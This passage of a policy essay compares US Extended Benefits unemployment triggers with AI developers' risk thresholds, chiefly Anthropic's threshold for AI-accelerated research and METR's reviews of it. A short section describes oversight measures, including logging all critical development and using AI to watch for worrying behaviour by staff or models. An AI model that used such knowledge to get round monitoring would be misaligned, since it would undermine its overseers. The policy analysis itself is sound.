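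The counts are low partly because many governors in both earlier recessions ended EB when a temporary extension became available, since the federal government paid for all of the extension but only half of EB. To remove this effect, Vroman and Woodbury calculated whether a given trigger would have been on in each state and month. They then estimated how many of the people who used up regular benefits lived in states with EB.

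For 1990–94, the 5% trigger with its lookback would have covered about 1% of them, and the old 4% trigger about 11%. For 2000 to mid-2002, the figures were less than 1% and about 6%. Raising the threshold by one percentage point therefore removed most of the coverage, but even the old level would have missed about nine people in ten. A fixed threshold can become stricter over time. The IUR reached any given level less often than in the early 1980s because unemployment had fallen and a smaller share of the unemployed were claiming benefits.

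### Testing a threshold against past data

Vroman and Woodbury tested 21 triggers this way, and anyone proposing a threshold could do the same before adopting it. Some of their results for the TUR appear below, each giving the share of people using up regular benefits who lived in states where EB would have been on. The labour market was weak in 1980–84, 1990–94 and 2000–02, and the economy was expanding in the other two periods.

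| TUR trigger | 1980–84 | 1985–89 | 1990–94 | 1995–99 | 2000–02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% with 110% lookback | 42% | 7% | 37% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 6.5%, no lookback | 86% | 52% | 63% | 14% | 2% |
| 7.5%, no lookback | 71% | 30% | 37% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Removing the lookback would have doubled coverage in the deep slump of the early 1980s, but also extended benefits for half of these people during the expansion that followed. A higher threshold is a poor substitute for the lookback. The 7.5% trigger covers the same share as the lookback version in 1990–94 but more than four times as many people in 1985–89. Not all of that extra coverage was a false alarm, since national unemployment was still about 7% in 1985 and 1986. The lookback distinguished slumps from expansions, but it missed more than half of these people in the worst slump.

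The choice of test period matters too, because a threshold tested only on a mild recession can seem hardly worth adopting. Vroman and Woodbury conclude that EB would have grown only modestly if every state had adopted the TUR option. They base this on 2000–02, when the option would have covered 2.2% of people using up their benefits, compared with 0.7% under the mandatory trigger. But the 2001 recession was mild, and their data end in June 2002, before unemployment peaked. In 1990–94, by their figures, the option would have covered 37%, compared with 1% under the mandatory trigger.

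Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, ran their simulations on a longer record of weekly claims and unemployment data, from EB's creation in 1970 to 2005. They judged triggers on timeliness, breadth and duration (roughly, whether benefits start and stop at the right time, how widely they reach and how long they last). They concluded that the existing triggers fail as a way of extending benefits and that minor adjustments were unlikely to help.

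The earlier simulations suggest one reason why. A legislature that lowers the threshold and tightens the lookback may end up with much the same programme. A TUR trigger of 6.5% with a 120% lookback, one of 7.5% with a 110% lookback and one of 8.5% with no lookback would each have been on for 11–13% of the time from 1978 to 2002. Wenger and Walters instead designed "fix point" triggers, which turned EB on and off at better times and did better on all three criteria than every trigger Congress had enacted and the other common proposals. The 2007–09 recession would be a stronger test of them, because nobody could have fitted a trigger to it in 2006.

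Past data cannot settle how much coverage is worth paying for. Vroman and Woodbury found no agreed theory of how long benefits should last at different points in the business cycle, so in practice the level depends on how much lawmakers want to spend. They point out that a government short of money could set the threshold so high that the programme existed in law but never turned on, and so cost nothing.

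An AI developer could apply a proposed threshold to the results of models it has already tested, to see which model would have crossed it first and how much time that would have left to prepare safeguards. This could reveal that every model crosses the threshold, or that none does. But it couldn't reveal that models cross the threshold too late, say by a year, because there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare with test scores. EB thresholds can be checked this way because past recessions show who needed benefits.

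A threshold without a number is also harder to test against past cases. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company could still give two groups the evidence it had about an older model and see whether they reach the same decision, although that would test the groups' judgment more than the threshold.

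### When unemployment is high but no longer rising

The lookback can end benefits while jobs are still scarce, as it did for tens of thousands of people in California in May 2012. Unemployment there was close to 11%, far above both TUR thresholds, but it had stopped rising. A rate of 11% meets the 110% test only if the rate was 10% or lower in one of the comparison years, and California's had already risen above 10% early in 2009. The IUR trigger could not keep the benefits going, partly because it left out people on extensions.

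The lookback may have arisen mainly because adjusting each state's weekly claims for the seasons was costly and difficult, an explanation Bell and colleagues cite from Wenger and Walters. Comparing January with previous Januaries avoids the need for adjustment. That reason does not apply to the TUR, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics already seasonally adjusts.

A better argument for the lookback is that some places always have high unemployment. Vroman and Woodbury give Alaska and Puerto Rico as examples. A trigger based on the level alone could keep EB on there for years, although Congress intended the programme for downturns. Longer benefits may still help people there, but they would then be part of the ordinary insurance system, and a legislature might prefer to decide on them separately.

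The federal Advisory Council, which recommended a TUR trigger without a lookback in 1994, called lookbacks "not helpful". According to the Congressional Research Service, the council found that they made EB start later and end earlier than it should. The simulations above support this criticism for deep slumps, but they also show how many more people a trigger without a lookback would cover in good years.

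In December 2010, Congress temporarily let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two. The Department of Labor says the option covered weeks up to the end of 2013. The Congressional Research Service gives the starting date as 17 December 2011, which must be a misprint, since the act passed in 2010 and the Department of Labor gives that year. Each state had to change its own law to use the longer comparison, which applied only where the ordinary one would have left Extended Benefits off. It helped states whose unemployment had risen sharply in 2009 and then stayed high. But if unemployment jumps and stays flat, a third comparison year keeps benefits on for only one more year.

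A rule could avoid this by using the lookback to decide when benefits start and the level alone to decide when they stop. A state where unemployment jumped from 7% to 11% would qualify and would keep EB until the rate fell below 6.5%, while a state that had been at 8% for a decade would not qualify. But benefits could continue for many years if a slump became permanent, so legislators might also want to set a date to review them.

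### Ending benefits

EB's 13-week minimum periods keep benefits from switching on and off every few weeks. The national trigger of 1970 also helped prevent this by turning off only after three months in a row below 4.5%. It could also restart benefits in a state during the 13 weeks after they had ended, when the state's own trigger could not. Since Congress abolished the national trigger, a state hit by mass layoffs just after EB ends has had to wait until the 13 weeks are over.

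A separate, lower exit level would also prevent frequent switching, but it could keep benefits on for a long time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* counts the states that would still have had extended benefits under different exit levels. If benefits had continued until unemployment fell to 6%, 27 states would have had them in 2014 and seven in 2016. With an exit level of 5%, 37 states would have had them in 2014 and 21 in 2016, seven years after the recession ended.

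Tiers make the end of benefits less abrupt. When a state's TUR falls from 8.2% to 7.8%, the maximum drops from 20 weeks to 13 instead of to zero. However, both TUR tiers use the same lookback, so a state at 11% that fails the lookback test goes straight from 20 weeks to none. Tiers also add work for the agencies that apply them. Vroman and Woodbury report that the length of benefits in Pennsylvania changed nine times during the temporary extension of 1991–94. Congress caused five changes by altering the programme, and the state's moves between the low and high unemployment tiers caused the other four.

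The rule's writers must also decide what happens to people partway through a claim. Under the EB statute, as amended, people can receive extended benefits only for weeks that begin during the state's EB period. Someone who qualified for 13 weeks and has received five when the period ends loses the other eight. This is called a hard landing. A soft landing closes the programme to new claimants but lets existing ones draw what remains. Congress gave the temporary extension that began in 2002 a soft landing. As the law stood in 2003, people could not join after December but could keep receiving payments until the end of March.

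Soft landings cost more, and some of the money goes to people after the labour market has recovered. In exchange, claimants know how long their benefits will last. A hard landing cuts off everyone in a state in the same week, which probably increases the pressure on Congress to step in.

### How exact the rule has to be

Until 2016, no law or regulation specified whether to round the TUR ratio to two decimal places or cut off the remaining digits, and the choice could decide whether a state passed the lookback. In April 2011, Georgia's TUR was 10.0%, up from 9.1% two years earlier, a ratio of 1.0989. Georgia passed the two-year test if the Department rounded the ratio to 110%, but failed if it cut the ratio off at 109%.

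Rounding a reading instead of cutting off its extra digits rarely changes whether it meets the test. The Department of Labor applied both methods to every state with the total unemployment rate option from 1993 to September 2011. Of 2,271 monthly readings, 1,170 met the test with the digits cut off and 1,177 with rounding. In a second simulation, with 13,000 randomly generated readings for 13 states, rounding increased the number that met the test by 1.7%. But in the seven historical cases where the results differed, rounding would have allowed an estimated 148,000 more people to start receiving Extended Benefits.

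Three of the seven cases fell in March and April 2011. The Department announced the switch to rounding in a guidance letter that May and backdated it to 16 April. There is no sign that it chose rounding to help particular states, and its statistical argument was reasonable. Still, settling the question in 1993 would have taken almost no effort, and the Department would not have had to choose a method when it could see which states would gain.

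Anthropic has had to settle a larger ambiguity in its threshold for automated research. One way for a model to cross the threshold is to contribute to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company defines as double the earlier rate. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which multiplies effective compute by 81 rather than 18.

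It was unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count, because the existing trend might just be continuing. That answer is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. But research could then come to depend heavily on AI without crossing this part of the threshold, much as unemployment can be high without passing a lookback. Another part covers models that can replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

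### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers can judge a model by the total danger it poses or by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from models already available. A marginal test seems to have the same weakness as a lookback, because once every leading model is dangerous, no single one adds much danger.

Suppose a group of novices has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with the resources of 2023, and each new model raises that chance by two percentage points. A developer promises stricter safeguards for any model that raises the chance by at least five points compared with what is already available. No model does, but after five releases the chance is 11%. If the developer had promised to measure the increase from 2023, the third model would have triggered the safeguards.

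The baseline can also move faster than it does in EB, where a state's lookback depends on its own past and advances by one year each year. A marginal test depends on what other developers have released, so one company's launch immediately makes everyone else's next model look less significant. Two developers could each cite the other's model to justify a release. Both might be right that their own model adds little danger, even though the danger would be lower if neither had released one.

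Marginal tests make most sense when nobody can control the existing danger. Once people have downloaded a capable model that lacks safeguards, nobody can recall the copies. Restricting another model with the same abilities would inconvenience legitimate researchers and stop very few attackers. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

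These arguments depend on what counts as already available. A rival's model should not count towards the baseline if effective safeguards prevent the public from getting dangerous help from it. The baseline must also exclude any danger that the developers could remove by acting together. Otherwise, each developer could treat the others' decisions as something no one could change.

Anthropic allows marginal arguments but attaches conditions. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve themselves. The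 company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

That last promise keeps the absolute level visible, which EB's lookback does not do for a person whose benefits have ended. But the policy does not set a level of total risk at which marginal arguments stop being acceptable. Under a stricter rule, a company would use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and consider other companies' models only when choosing its response. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons comes close to such a baseline, since the suggested comparison is between a model's help and what people could do in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023.

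### When safeguards can be lifted

Unemployment falls after a recession, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not lose that ability with time. This is a good reason for AI commitments to have stricter exit rules than EB. Anthropic says it may change the details of its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but will keep them at least as strong. Other safeguards described in its risk reports have looser terms. The company can depart from them if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

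The policy therefore has no test that would switch the weapons safeguards off. One low score can't end them, but they could stay in place even if they later prove unnecessary or block too much legitimate biology. Anthropic partly addresses this by exempting some trusted users from the classifiers. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the safeguards for automated research, which would work like EB's tiers.

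A pause, by contrast, has conditions for ending. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as necessary if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the obligation to wait even if Anthropic's own model was as dangerous as before.

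## Allowing for late and mistaken readings

A threshold set at the right level can still trigger action too late, because it depends on a reading of conditions from weeks or months ago. The reading may also be wrong. Waiting for more data reduces errors but adds to the delay, so anyone who writes a trigger has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for acting sooner.

### Where the delay comes from

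EB uses averages so that one unusual week or month won't start benefits. Suppose layoffs raise a state's weekly insured unemployment rate from 3% to 7% overnight, and it stays there. The 13-week average rises by about 0.3 points a week and passes 5% only in the seventh week. Payments start three weeks later, in the tenth week of the slump.

The total unemployment rate takes longer because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes state figures monthly, about three weeks after each month ends. If a state's rate jumps from 5% to 8% at the start of June, its three-month average is 6% for June and 7% for July. The July figure comes out in the second half of August, and benefits begin in September, more than three months after the jump.

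Unemployment rarely jumps like this. When it climbs gradually, most of the delay comes from setting the threshold as a level of unemployment. The national rate was about 5% when the recession began. It did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months later (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber 2022, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*). A state that starts at 3% reaches the same threshold even later, although its workers may be losing jobs just as quickly.

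A short delay in extending benefits may not hurt someone laid off at the start of a recession, who still has up to 26 weeks of regular benefits. It harms people who were already out of work, because their benefits run out just as employers cut back on hiring. Congress has often tried to help them afterwards. The temporary extension that began in July 2008 reached back to May 2007, so many people who had run out of regular benefits before it started could still claim, though they had gone without that income in the meantime.

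A trigger could instead respond to the rise in unemployment. A bill introduced in January 2008 would have extended benefits by up to 26 weeks whenever the number of unemployed people was at least a million higher than a year earlier. The Congressional Research Service found that in past recessions, unemployment first met this test three to five months after the recession began. It estimated that the trigger would have extended benefits eight to twelve months earlier than Congress did.

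That estimate fits the recessions that began in 1981, 1990 and 2001, when extensions took effect 12 to 16 months in. It can't be right for 2008, because Congress's extension began seven months into the recession, and the trigger could have started one at most four months earlier. A trigger set at a fixed number of people also becomes easier to reach as the population grows. A million people were a little under 1% of the labour force in 1980 and are about 0.6% now.

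### Readings that later change

State unemployment rates are estimates. The survey used to produce them covers few households in most states, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines it with other data in a statistical model and revises the estimates as better information arrives. Whether benefits start depends on the first published figure, so a state can gain or lose weeks of benefits because of an error that the Bureau later corrects.

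Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) used these errors as a natural experiment in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*. The law lengthens benefits where unemployment is already high, which normally makes it hard to tell whether longer benefits raise unemployment. But errors in the data change the length of benefits without any change in the labour market.

In April 2013, for example, the published unemployment rate was 5.9% in Louisiana and 6.9% in Wisconsin. Under the temporary extension then in force, a state needed a rate of at least 6% to qualify for a second tier of benefits. People in Wisconsin could therefore draw 28 extra weeks of benefits, while people in Louisiana could draw only 14. Revised data later showed that the two states had nearly the same rate, so the difference in benefits came largely from a measurement error.

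For each state and month, the three economists worked out how long benefits would have lasted if the revised data had been available, and compared this with the actual duration. They then looked at how unemployment changed where errors had lengthened or shortened benefits, and found small effects. They estimated that the extensions after 2008, which allowed up to 99 weeks of benefits in some states, raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. The national rate rose by about five points in that slump.

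This suggests that a false alarm in EB mainly costs money. At the average payment in June 2014, 13 weeks of benefits came to about $4,100 per person. That money is not all wasted, because it goes to people who are out of work and who would go without it if the alarm were missed.

However, much of the evidence comes from a period when jobs were scarce and benefits were already long. An error also lasts only until the data improve, so employers may respond less to it than to an extension they expect to continue. A false alarm in EB adds weeks to the ordinary 26 and so affects everyone who reaches that limit, whereas weeks added after a year and a half affect only the people still claiming by then. Acosta, Mueller, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) treat these as separate cases in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic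 Research. A small effect from extending very long benefits therefore doesn't establish what a false alarm would do in a boom.

### The Sahm rule

If false alarms do fairly little harm, a trigger can act on weaker evidence. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for sending people stimulus payments early in a recession. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the past year. A rise from 3.5% to 4% counts as much as one from 6% to 6.5%, so the rule can trigger payments before unemployment is high.

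Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested the idea as a trigger for unemployment benefits. They compared one national rule with separate state rules, which required a rise of either 0.5 points or one point. They then measured the change in the state's unemployment rate six months after each alarm. After a national alarm, the rate had risen by at least another point in about half the cases and had not fallen in any. After a state alarm, it had often stayed the same or fallen, especially under the 0.5-point rule.

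They attribute some of these false alarms to errors in the first published state rates. The rule magnifies such errors because it compares the latest reading with the lowest of the past year, which is likely to be one that was too low by mistake. Suppose a state's true rate never changes, but each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The lowest of 12 readings will then be about half a point too low on average, and the state will have a roughly even chance of meeting the 0.5-point test in any month. Real three-month averages overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

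The national rule also missed few of the steep rises that the state rules caught, so Chodorow-Reich and colleagues preferred it. But like EB's abolished national trigger, it pays benefits even where jobs are easy to find. Some proposals would instead use areas smaller than a state, since a depressed city can't qualify if the rest of its state is doing well. The Congressional Research Service notes that such areas would be hard to define and that the data for them might not be accurate enough.

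Early action also directs more of the money to times when jobs are easier to find. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 policies over 2001–2015, in which the national Sahm rule added either no extra weeks of benefits, 26 weeks or 52 weeks, for six months. In no case did adding the rule mean that the average week of extended benefits was paid in a weaker labour market, because the rule can signal a recession while unemployment is still very low. Even Congress's improvised extensions compared well on this measure of labour-market weakness. But the measure somewhat favours late action, since unemployment usually peaks well after a recession begins, and it puts little weight on helping the people whose benefits run out in the first months.

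The national rule's good record is based on little evidence, because the simulated years contain only two recessions and fifty states in the same recession are not fifty independent tests. The rule gave a new signal in August 2024, after the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported unemployment of 4.3% for July. That brought the three-month average to 4.13%, 0.53 percentage points above its low of the past year.

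No recession followed that year. Output kept growing, and unemployment was down to 4% by January 2025. Part of the earlier rise had come from people joining the labour force, including many recent immigrants, rather than from layoffs. Sahm had warned that this could make her rule misleading. If the rule had controlled benefits, people across the country could have drawn an extra 26 weeks or more of payments when about 4% of the labour force was unemployed.

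Unemployment really had risen, so more accurate data would not have prevented this false alarm. In earlier decades a rise of that size had accompanied a recession, but this time it did not. A trigger that acts early depends on such past relationships as well as on the current reading, and those relationships are hardest to trust when the economy, or a technology, is changing in a new way.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

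Test scores for AI models also describe the past, since a developer has to design and train a model before testing it. This delay matters most when the danger is that AI will speed up AI research. The clearest evidence would be several models in a row that improve faster than the old trend, but by then the faster research would have been under way for some time.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly allows for this. One way to meet it is for AI to advance as much in one year as it ordinarily would in two. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this rate, so it need not wait until the faster progress shows up in finished models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration if it continues.

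The company has to compare the new pace with two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline can move, much like a lookback. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but better management and more hardware raise this to 27-fold for three generations. Doubling the pace would then require 729-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. A year of 81-fold growth would no longer qualify, even if AI had caused the whole increase from 27-fold.

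In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already asked the company for more leading indicators. Anthropic's report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence, partly because of its small sample, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before AI could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

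Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report*, on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. The company now used Claude heavily in its own research, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production. That share rises early but is a poor measure of the overall pace of research, because writing code is only one part of the work. Anthropic's leading indicators suggested that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", which would leave it below the threshold. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

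METR had access to a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private version's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

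"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true but gave readers a poor idea of how close the reading was to 2. Even with the full figures, a difference of 0.03 could not have settled the matter, because the uncertainty was many times larger. A reading of 2.03 would not have settled it either, because the judgement also depended on what had caused the acceleration and whether it would continue.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of the following months, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

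The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range around METR's estimate at roughly 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) He adds that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR included recent models that Anthropic was using internally. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Outsiders therefore face a further delay, since they see a model's results only when the company releases the model or shares the results. METR's Cotra concluded from the new study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

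Anthropic's own position changed between filings for its planned public share sale. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. An amendment on 2 November, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, added that this had happened before and that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

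On 10 November, Anthropic announced in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a particular model and the announcement concerns the expected course of research.

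Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An investor reading the risk factors could learn of the decision more easily than someone tracking the safety policy.

The forecast allowed Anthropic to act before observed results made it certain, but the company may still have acted late. If the July models had crossed the threshold, nearly four months passed before the announcement. At double the ordinary pace, that is almost eight months of ordinary progress. In Anthropic's example of 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would have grown about fourfold, enough to require a full new round of tests under the May 2025 policy.

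### What follows from meeting the threshold

Under the policy, Anthropic now has to do ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It must also reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Its internal testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The company must assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and publish its progress on all these measures in risk reports with outside review.

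Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for most of this work. Extended Benefits (EB) has a fixed start date, whereas Anthropic puts its detailed goals in a separate roadmap that it can revise. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer at this level make a strong argument that its models won't significantly help even state-backed attackers cause a catastrophe, and that neither malicious insiders nor the models themselves will cause one. But it doesn't commit to following this recommendation if other developers don't. It promises delays only in certain competitive situations, such as the clear lead described earlier. If all competitors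 with similarly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must also delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The forecast also makes it less clear which rules apply. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The promise to delay when in the lead also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop". Anthropic has now met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it. An expected model could therefore fall under the promise to delay while the company's existing models do not trigger the required review. A commitment that allows action on forecasts should specify which duties begin with the forecast and which begin only once the model exists.

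### Acting before the reading is certain

Acting on forecasts can gain the most time, but forecasts are the hardest grounds for a decision to verify. A company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard can say it doesn't expect the condition to be met, and outsiders will struggle to prove that it should. When a company announces that it does expect the condition to be met but withholds its forecasts, as Anthropic did, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is right. Developers could reduce the problem by recording dated, numerical forecasts and comparing them with later results. Anthropic's policy also limits the problem by applying to observed or expected acceleration, so a forecast can bring action forward but can't postpone it once acceleration has been observed.

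Some forecasts will be wrong, as the Sahm signal was in 2024. If the acceleration Anthropic expects does not happen, the extra logging and security research will have used money and staff time, but much of the work will still be useful. A mistaken pause would be harder to justify to the people it hurt, and it could discourage the company from acting on its next forecast.

A rule can also require action when the threshold lies within the reading's margin of error. The ASL-3 rule did something similar by applying when it was unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so it could not rule out that Anthropic had reached a factor of two. If later estimates had the same proportional uncertainty, a rule triggered when the top of the range reaches two would apply at an estimate of about 1.3, while one triggered when the bottom reaches two would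 apply at about 2.9. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters far more than the difference between 1.97 and two.

Acting at 1.3 would produce more false alarms, and the rule would depend on a range that is partly a matter of judgement. A developer could delay action by reporting a range that is too narrow. But a wide range would trigger safeguards sooner, so an honest developer would have a reason to improve its measurements. EB creates no such incentive, because its rule doesn't account for the margin of error in the TUR.

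Anthropic's first policy set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models the company tested and the dangerous level. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to support a precise figure. A fixed buffer also gives less time as research speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, but at 81-fold growth it lasts about five. A developer that needs eight months to build a safeguard would have enough time only in the first case. It would be better to set the buffer in months of expected progress and recalculate it regularly, although that would mean relying on forecasts again.

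An early-warning level avoids some of these difficulties by starting a milder response at a lower reading. In one scheme that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated, a state would get 13 extra weeks of benefits at 5.5% unemployment, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The lowest tier reaches people sooner and doesn't commit the government to a full year of payments if the slump turns out to be mild. It also costs more, because many states pass 5.5% without reaching 6.5%.

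For AI research, a developer could start fuller logging and monthly measurements at an acceleration of 1.3, bring in outside reviewers at 1.6, and require its strongest safeguards at two. It would then have gathered evidence and prepared its safeguards before it had to make the hardest decision. The figures are only examples, and each level would need a definition as careful as the existing one. Staff might also get used to frequent warnings and pay less attention by the time the reading approached two.

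How early a rule should take effect depends on what it requires. Better record-keeping or thirteen weeks of benefits would do limited harm if the alarm were false, so a noisy indicator or a forecast is enough to justify them. A long pause in development needs stronger evidence, unless waiting for that evidence could allow an irreversible catastrophe. At present, meeting Anthropic's threshold mostly triggers logging, testing, security research and reporting. These measures are useful and impose little burden, so there was a good case for acting in July, when the company's own figures already implied a factor of 1.97.

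## Keeping the measured party from controlling the result

When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its progress had not yet doubled in speed, it was measuring itself, and a higher result could have given it new duties. States are in a similar position with Extended Benefits (EB), since they calculate their own insured unemployment rates (IURs) and normally pay half the cost if the benefits turn on.

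A measured party can influence the result in three ways. It can report a figure it knows to be wrong. It can choose which rule applies, for instance by keeping an optional trigger out of state law. It can also shape the conditions that produce the reading, so that an accurate measurement comes out lower. Only the first is necessarily dishonest. States have chosen their rules openly, through ordinary legislation, and their benefit policies probably also hold down the insured unemployment rate. Bell and colleagues blame the early end of Extended Benefits in 2020 and 2021 on the formula, not on false reports by states.

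### How states chose their triggers

The number of states with the TUR option rose from ten before the pandemic to about half of all states by the spring of 2021, after the federal government temporarily took over the full cost of EB. According to Bell and colleagues, federal money tied to the TUR trigger led legislatures to pass the option and then repeal it several times.

Other legislatures had no need to repeal the option because they had adopted it only for periods when the federal government pays the full cost. In *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits*, an analysis for the Niskanen Center think tank, Raderman (2022) found that only twelve states had a permanent TUR trigger. The rest either had no TUR trigger or had one that lapsed when full federal funding ended. In states where the trigger lapses, access to longer benefits depends on the federal budget as well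 as on unemployment.

A state has more to gain from repealing its TUR option when the federal government pays a smaller share of EB. In mid-March 2021, about 400,000 people in California were drawing EB, at a total cost of roughly $140 million a week. The state's IUR was close to falling below 5%, after which only the TUR option would keep benefits on. If the option kept them on for another 13 weeks and the number of claimants stayed the same, benefits would total $1.82 billion. At a 50% state share, California's unemployment fund would lose $910 million, which employers would eventually have to replace through payroll taxes. The legislature could avoid that loss by repealing the option, whereas repeal would save the fund nothing if the state's share were 0%, even with the same labour market.

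A legislature could have good reasons to want that saving, especially if its fund is nearly empty. But repeal would also cost the state's residents $910 million in federal money, which weakens the incentive to repeal.

Full federal funding for EB ended in September 2021. Raderman reports that EB then stopped in California, Illinois and New York even though their TURs were still above 6.5%. New York, with unemployment of 7.7%, cut off benefits for more than 650,000 people. Neighbouring New Jersey had lower unemployment, at 7.2%, but it had adopted the trigger permanently and could keep paying more than 100,000 long-term unemployed people. Of the six states where EB ended around that time, five could have kept it for at least two more months if their laws had not required full federal funding.

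Cost doesn't explain everything, because some states declined the option even when it was free. Raderman counted 18 states without the TUR trigger where EB ended earlier than it would have with one. Their average TUR at that point was 7.7%. In early 2021, according to the think tank People's Policy Project, Arizona, Hawaii, Louisiana, Maryland and Mississippi had EB off solely because they had not adopted the option. Their legislators may have objected to longer benefits or simply not got round to changing the law. (Some states also ended temporary federal benefits early in 2021, but that was an override, not a choice of trigger.)

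Colorado changed its rule in the other direction. Its EB programme turned off in November 2020 because the IUR was too low. The state then added the TUR trigger, and the Department of Labor's notice of 28 February 2021 listed EB as on again. A state normally has to wait out the 13-week minimum period, but Congress had waived it in December and let states apply a new TUR trigger to weeks going back to 1 November.

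Although Colorado's change helped people who needed benefits and New York's law hurt them, a worker in either state who lost a job in 2019 could not have known which trigger would apply when regular benefits ran out. Raderman and the People's Policy Project both recommend that states adopt the TUR trigger permanently. A federal law could go further and require a year or two of notice before a repeal takes effect, so that a legislature could not drop the trigger just as it became expensive.

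### How benefit rules lower the IUR

States also affect EB through the duration of their regular benefits. Raderman points out that a shorter duration lowers the IUR, as strict eligibility does, because people who have used up their weeks are no longer counted.

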